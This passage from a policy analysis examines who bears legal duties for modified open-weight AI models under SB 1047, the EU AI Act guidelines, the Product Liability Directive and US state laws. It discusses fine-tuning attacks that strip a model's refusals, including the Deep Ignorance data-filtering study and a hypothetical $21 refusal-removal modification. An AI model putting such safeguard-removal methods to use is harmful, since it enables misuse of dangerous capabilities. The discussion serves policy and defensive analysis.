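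In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of models by removing documents about biological threats from the training data. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered data, then attacked them by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, 30 times as many as modification A uses. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool might.

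The attack in *Deep Ignorance* was also cheap because the models were small. By the usual formula, it took about 1.2×10^19 FLOP, or $9 at the 2024 price. The hypothetical model has more than 70 times as many parameters, and an attacker might spend thousands of dollars fine-tuning it. The study does not establish that filtering would still work at that scale.

Even so, the two studies weaken the claim that original developers can't foresee what others will do. Malicious fine-tuning is probably the modification that matters most, and a developer can try it first on its own copy. Filtering the training data would make removing a model's refusals much less useful to an attacker, since the model would still lack the knowledge that was filtered out. Such work would also have raised the standard for other developers under SB 1047, since courts could compare developers' protocols. A company that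 skipped worst-case testing after OpenAI had published its method would have had to justify that decision.

Neither technique comes close to a guarantee. OpenAI could reassure itself that its open model was weaker than a closed one it already considered acceptable, but a developer about to release the most capable model in the world would have no such comparison. Comparing a model with other open models would miss a gradual increase in danger, because each release would pass if it were only slightly more dangerous than the last. SB 1047's "materially enabled" test might have had the same problem. Attackers' methods also improve after the weights are released. Filtering works better for specialised knowledge, such as how to enhance a virus, than for hacking, which overlaps so much with ordinary programming that a developer could hardly remove one without damaging the other.

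A company that can afford to train a covered model therefore seems able to take reasonable care, but doing so will sometimes mean keeping the weights private. Lofgren wanted to avoid that outcome, and better testing can make it rarer but can't eliminate it.

### The governor's reasons for the veto

Newsom's (2024) veto message does not mention derivatives, fine-tuning or open models. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, without considering whether the system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe to act, but wanted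 rules with a firmer empirical basis.

These arguments conflict, because the one about cost, with its concern for small models, suggests a broader law, while the one about use, with its concern for basic functions, suggests a narrower one. Senator Wiener's office made a similar complaint in its response to the veto. The point about specialised models is also weaker for modified models, because many specialised models are fine-tuned versions of large ones, which SB 1047 was meant to reach through the original developer. The bill would have missed specialised models built from scratch or from a smaller base.

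How a model is deployed matters a great deal when the worry is a flawed medical or hiring tool. It is a less useful guide for an open-weight model that somebody might turn into a weapon, because the attacker chooses the setting after the original developer has lost control of the weights. Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, wrote that the bill's strict standards mostly meant having a safety policy, publishing it and following it.

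Newsom promised to work with the legislature on a replacement. Wiener said that until one passed, companies building extremely powerful AI would face "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

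## Who answers for a modified model under the laws passed since in the EU and the United States?

California adopted a replacement for SB 1047 in September 2025, but the EU has the more detailed rule on modified models. The European Commission expects a modifier to take on an original developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Of the four modifications of the invented model, only D is that large. California's new law sets a higher threshold, which none of the four reaches.

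### The one-third test

The AI Act places its duties for general-purpose AI models on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act, states that a model may be fine-tuned into a new one, and Recital 109 limits the duties of whoever does this. Neither recital specifies how much a model must change to count as new.

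Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original training compute as an indication of such a change. It published the guidelines in July 2025 and formally adopted them that November as C(2025) 7719. BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers*, a University of Trento summary of the November version, gives the same test and figures.

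Fine-tuning normally doesn't change the number of parameters, so by the usual formula the modifier has to train on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For the invented model, that means 20 trillion tokens, or 6×10^25 FLOP.

If a modifier can't be expected to know how much compute was used to train the original model and can't estimate it, the Commission instead uses a third of the threshold that put the original model in its legal category. That is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

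| Modification | Compute (FLOP) | Provider if the original compute is known? (over 6×10^25) | Provider under the fallback? (over 3.3×10^24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3×10^19 | No | No |
| B | 2×10^25 | No | Yes |
| C | 4×10^25 | No | Yes |
| D | 7×10^25 | Yes | Yes |

The companies behind B and C would therefore have a provider's duties or none, depending on what the original developer had disclosed. Anyone who downloads the weights can count the parameters, but the number of training tokens is often secret. Even a permitted estimate leaves some doubt about D, because the Commission allows a 30 percent margin of error. A modifier could honestly estimate the invented model's compute at anywhere from about 1.4×10^26 to 2.6×10^26 FLOP. The one-third threshold would then be between 4.6×10^25 and 8.6×10^25 FLOP, and D's compute is in the middle of that range.

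In April 2025, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* proposed fixed thresholds at which a company's changes to its own model would produce a distinct model: 3×10^21 FLOP for general-purpose models and 3×10^24 FLOP for those with systemic risk. If the higher threshold had applied to outside modifiers, it would have covered B, C and D. The final guidelines instead treat all of a company's changes to its own model as part of the same model's lifecycle, and use fixed thresholds for outside modifiers only as a fallback.

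The Commission prefers a relative threshold because training a large model on a given dataset takes more compute than training a small one on it. Under a fixed threshold, a company modifying a large model could become a provider for work that a company could do on a small model without becoming one. The Commission chose a third because it expects that much extra training to involve a lot of new data, which matters for copyright, and to change the model enough that regulators and other companies need to know about it. It also doubts that the original provider could foresee how such a large change would affect systemic risk. These are decent reasons for treating a modification above a third as significant, but they do little to show that a smaller one is not.

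### What a new provider has to do

A modifier that becomes a provider must document only its own contribution. It must describe the changes for regulators and for companies building on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the data it added. If it is based outside the EU, it must generally also appoint a representative there. The original developer remains the provider of the original model.

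The guidelines require much more when the original model carried systemic risk, though a reader of the European Commission's FAQ could miss this. The invented model is presumed to carry systemic risk because it is at 18 times the threshold, so the modified model counts as a systemic-risk model too. The company behind D would have to notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. The guidelines don't confine this safety work to the part of the model that the company changed. Releasing the weights under a free licence wouldn't remove these duties, because the exemptions for open-source models don't cover models with systemic risk.

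The company could still argue that its model doesn't belong in the category because it is less capable than the most advanced models. Safeguards wouldn't take the model out of the category, because in the Commission's view a model with good safeguards still has risks that somebody must manage.

### Composer and Kimi

The Commission said that few modifications were likely to meet its test in 2025 and called the test "primarily forward-looking". A plausible case appeared in 2026. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, built its coding models Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor reportedly contributed about 75 percent of the total compute for Composer 2 and 85 percent for Composer 2.5. If so, it added three times the original model's compute for Composer 2 and almost six times for Composer 2.5, above the one third needed to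 meet the test.

Some of that compute might not count, because when the original model has no systemic risk, the Commission counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the weights. Composer's training included reinforcement learning, which uses much of its compute to generate attempts, and it isn't obvious that this compute qualifies. This hardly matters, because Composer 2 would pass the threshold even if only an eighth of Cursor's share counted.

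Total training compute may matter more. Kimi K2.5 uses about 32 billion parameters for each token and trained on roughly 30 trillion tokens, which comes to about 6×10^24 FLOP, below the systemic-risk threshold. When a developer starts from existing weights, the guidelines include the compute used to train those weights in the new model's total. That would put Composer 2 at around 2.4×10^25 FLOP and Composer 2.5 at around 4×10^25. On these rough figures, both Composer models would be above the threshold, and Cursor would have safety duties that Moonshot never had.

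To make Cursor a provider, the model must also be general-purpose; compute alone isn't enough. The AI Office suggested in its consultation that a model trained only on code might be too narrow, but the final guidelines omit that example and treat code as a form of text. Cursor's model also probably still does many things besides programming, since it began as Kimi K2.5. Cursor must also have put the model on the EU market, and offering it to European customers inside an app would be enough.

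### Below the threshold

Modification A is far below the one-third threshold. The Commission's general test, read on its own, might still make whoever did it a provider, since removing the model's refusals could well be a significant change in systemic risk. The threshold is only indicative, and the guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment. The Commission's FAQ makes it much harder to argue that they are a provider, because under it modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed one third. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission enforces the Act and seems very unlikely to pursue somebody over a $21 fine-tune.

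Whoever made A might be outside the Act anyway. Putting a model on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not it is free, so a hobbyist who posts a modified model may not be putting it on the market. Someone who keeps the model on a private computer is not doing so either.

An original developer that provides a systemic-risk model must assess and reduce the model's risks for as long as it is in use. That duty covers everything the developer itself does to the model after the main training run. For changes by other people, the guidelines say only that "different considerations apply" and then explain what happens above the one-third threshold. Below that threshold, nobody has a clear duty to test the modified model itself.

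The original developer does have to think about such changes in advance. The Commission argues that providers can't foresee the effect of very large modifications, which suggests that they should foresee the effect of some smaller ones, such as the removal of refusals. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that providers can follow to show compliance, is more explicit. Providers that follow its safety chapter are expected to use safeguards that withstand adversarial pressure, including fine-tuning attacks, and to take into account how they release the model. This standard is demanding for open-weight models, because people can cheaply remove safeguards added after training.

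Hacker and Holweg propose closing the gap by changing which modifiers the law covers. Their test combines a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", a structured assessment of whether a modification introduces a risk or makes an existing one worse. This test could cover modification A, but it would require many small modifiers to carry out an assessment before they know whether the law applies to them.

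Two other parts of the guidelines can shift responsibility regardless of compute. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the original developer's service, the Commission treats the developer's control of the weights as an important factor in deciding who modified it. If the developer did, the change is part of the original model's lifecycle. If a developer releases a model outside the EU and clearly excludes its use in the EU, a company that nevertheless builds it into a product for the EU market becomes the model's provider, even if it modified nothing. A licence term can therefore move a provider's duties to another company, whereas SB 1047 would have voided contract terms that shifted liability to downloaders.

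### Rules that depend on use

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendments did not change the definition of a provider or the duties for general-purpose models, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that they did not postpone those duties. They did change two rules on AI systems that can apply to anyone who modifies a model, however little compute they use.

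One is a new ban on AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. If somebody fine-tunes an image model for this purpose and markets the result, the ban applies to them directly. It also applies to a company whose system was never meant for such images, if people can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them with it "without requiring significant technical modification" and the company lacks reasonable safeguards. This part of the ban doesn't cover images that require a significant modification, but the amendment doesn't define "significant". A court could go either way on a $21 fine-tune, which takes very little compute but does change the weights.

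The other rule concerns high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A company that turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one becomes its provider, and the company that first supplied the system stops being the provider of that version. Under the amended rule, the first supplier must help the new provider with documentation, known failure modes and technical access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. This rule transfers responsibility more clearly than the one for models, but most of the duties it transfers don't apply until December 2027 or later.

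### Who pays for the harm in Europe

The Commission's guidelines cover regulatory duties under the AI Act and don't affect liability. The new Product Liability Directive partly governs compensation. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

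Under the Directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it back on the market counts as a manufacturer, regardless of how much compute the modification used. Unless product safety rules already define a substantial modification, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and it must create a hazard or increase the risk. Modification A plainly increases the risk. But a careful developer will have foreseen that somebody would remove the refusals, and the more thoroughly its risk assessment covered this, the weaker the case for treating the author of A as a manufacturer. Read literally, the Directive could leave a developer with more of the liability because it assessed the risks well.

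A modifier that counts as a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the defect lies in a part of the product it didn't change. This is much harder to show for a fine-tuned model than for a car with new brakes, because the new training may have shifted every weight slightly. The original manufacturer can argue that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the product. If both are liable for the same damage, they are jointly and severally liable.

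The Directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. That will protect many hobbyists and perhaps some original developers. A company that builds such software into a commercial product still answers for the product.

Hacker and Holweg want the two regimes to match, so that a new provider under the AI Act would also be a new manufacturer under the Directive. At present a company could easily be one without being the other.

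The Commission has been able to enforce the regulatory duties of general-purpose model providers since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, order its recall and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### The American state laws

California's replacement for SB 1047 is SB 53, also by Senator Wiener, which took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier models, which are those trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. That total includes compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. Even modification A therefore produces a frontier model, because the invented model's original training had already passed 10^26 FLOP.

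This doesn't appear to make whoever made A a "frontier developer". SB 53 reserves that term for a person who has trained a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough compute of their own to meet the threshold. A lawyer could argue that the original run counts towards the modifier's total here too, because the threshold includes it. But then anybody who spent $21 on fine-tuning would have to publish a transparency report before release, which the legislature is very unlikely to have wanted. On the more natural reading, a modifier of the invented model would need to train it on another 33 trillion tokens to qualify, at a cost of about $70 million, and D is well short of that.

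SB 53 also does not make the original developer answer for what others do. It has no equivalent of SB 1047's covered model derivatives and imposes no duty to take reasonable care against critical harm. Developers must publish transparency reports and report serious safety incidents, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. A large developer may well discuss fine-tuning attacks in its framework, and could be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own commitments. If somebody used modification A to cause a catastrophe, victims seeking damages from the original developer would have to rely on ordinary negligence law, as they would have before SB 53.

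New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing amendments that brought it close to SB 53, though its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is shorter. The version the legislature passed that June counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if its compute cost more than $5 million. The EU guidelines, by contrast, leave the parent model's compute out of a distilled model's total, so a distilled copy of the invented model might face few duties in Europe however much it had learned from the original.

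Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. These audits provide more outside scrutiny than SB 53 does, because an auditor could notice that a developer had never tested its open model against fine-tuning.
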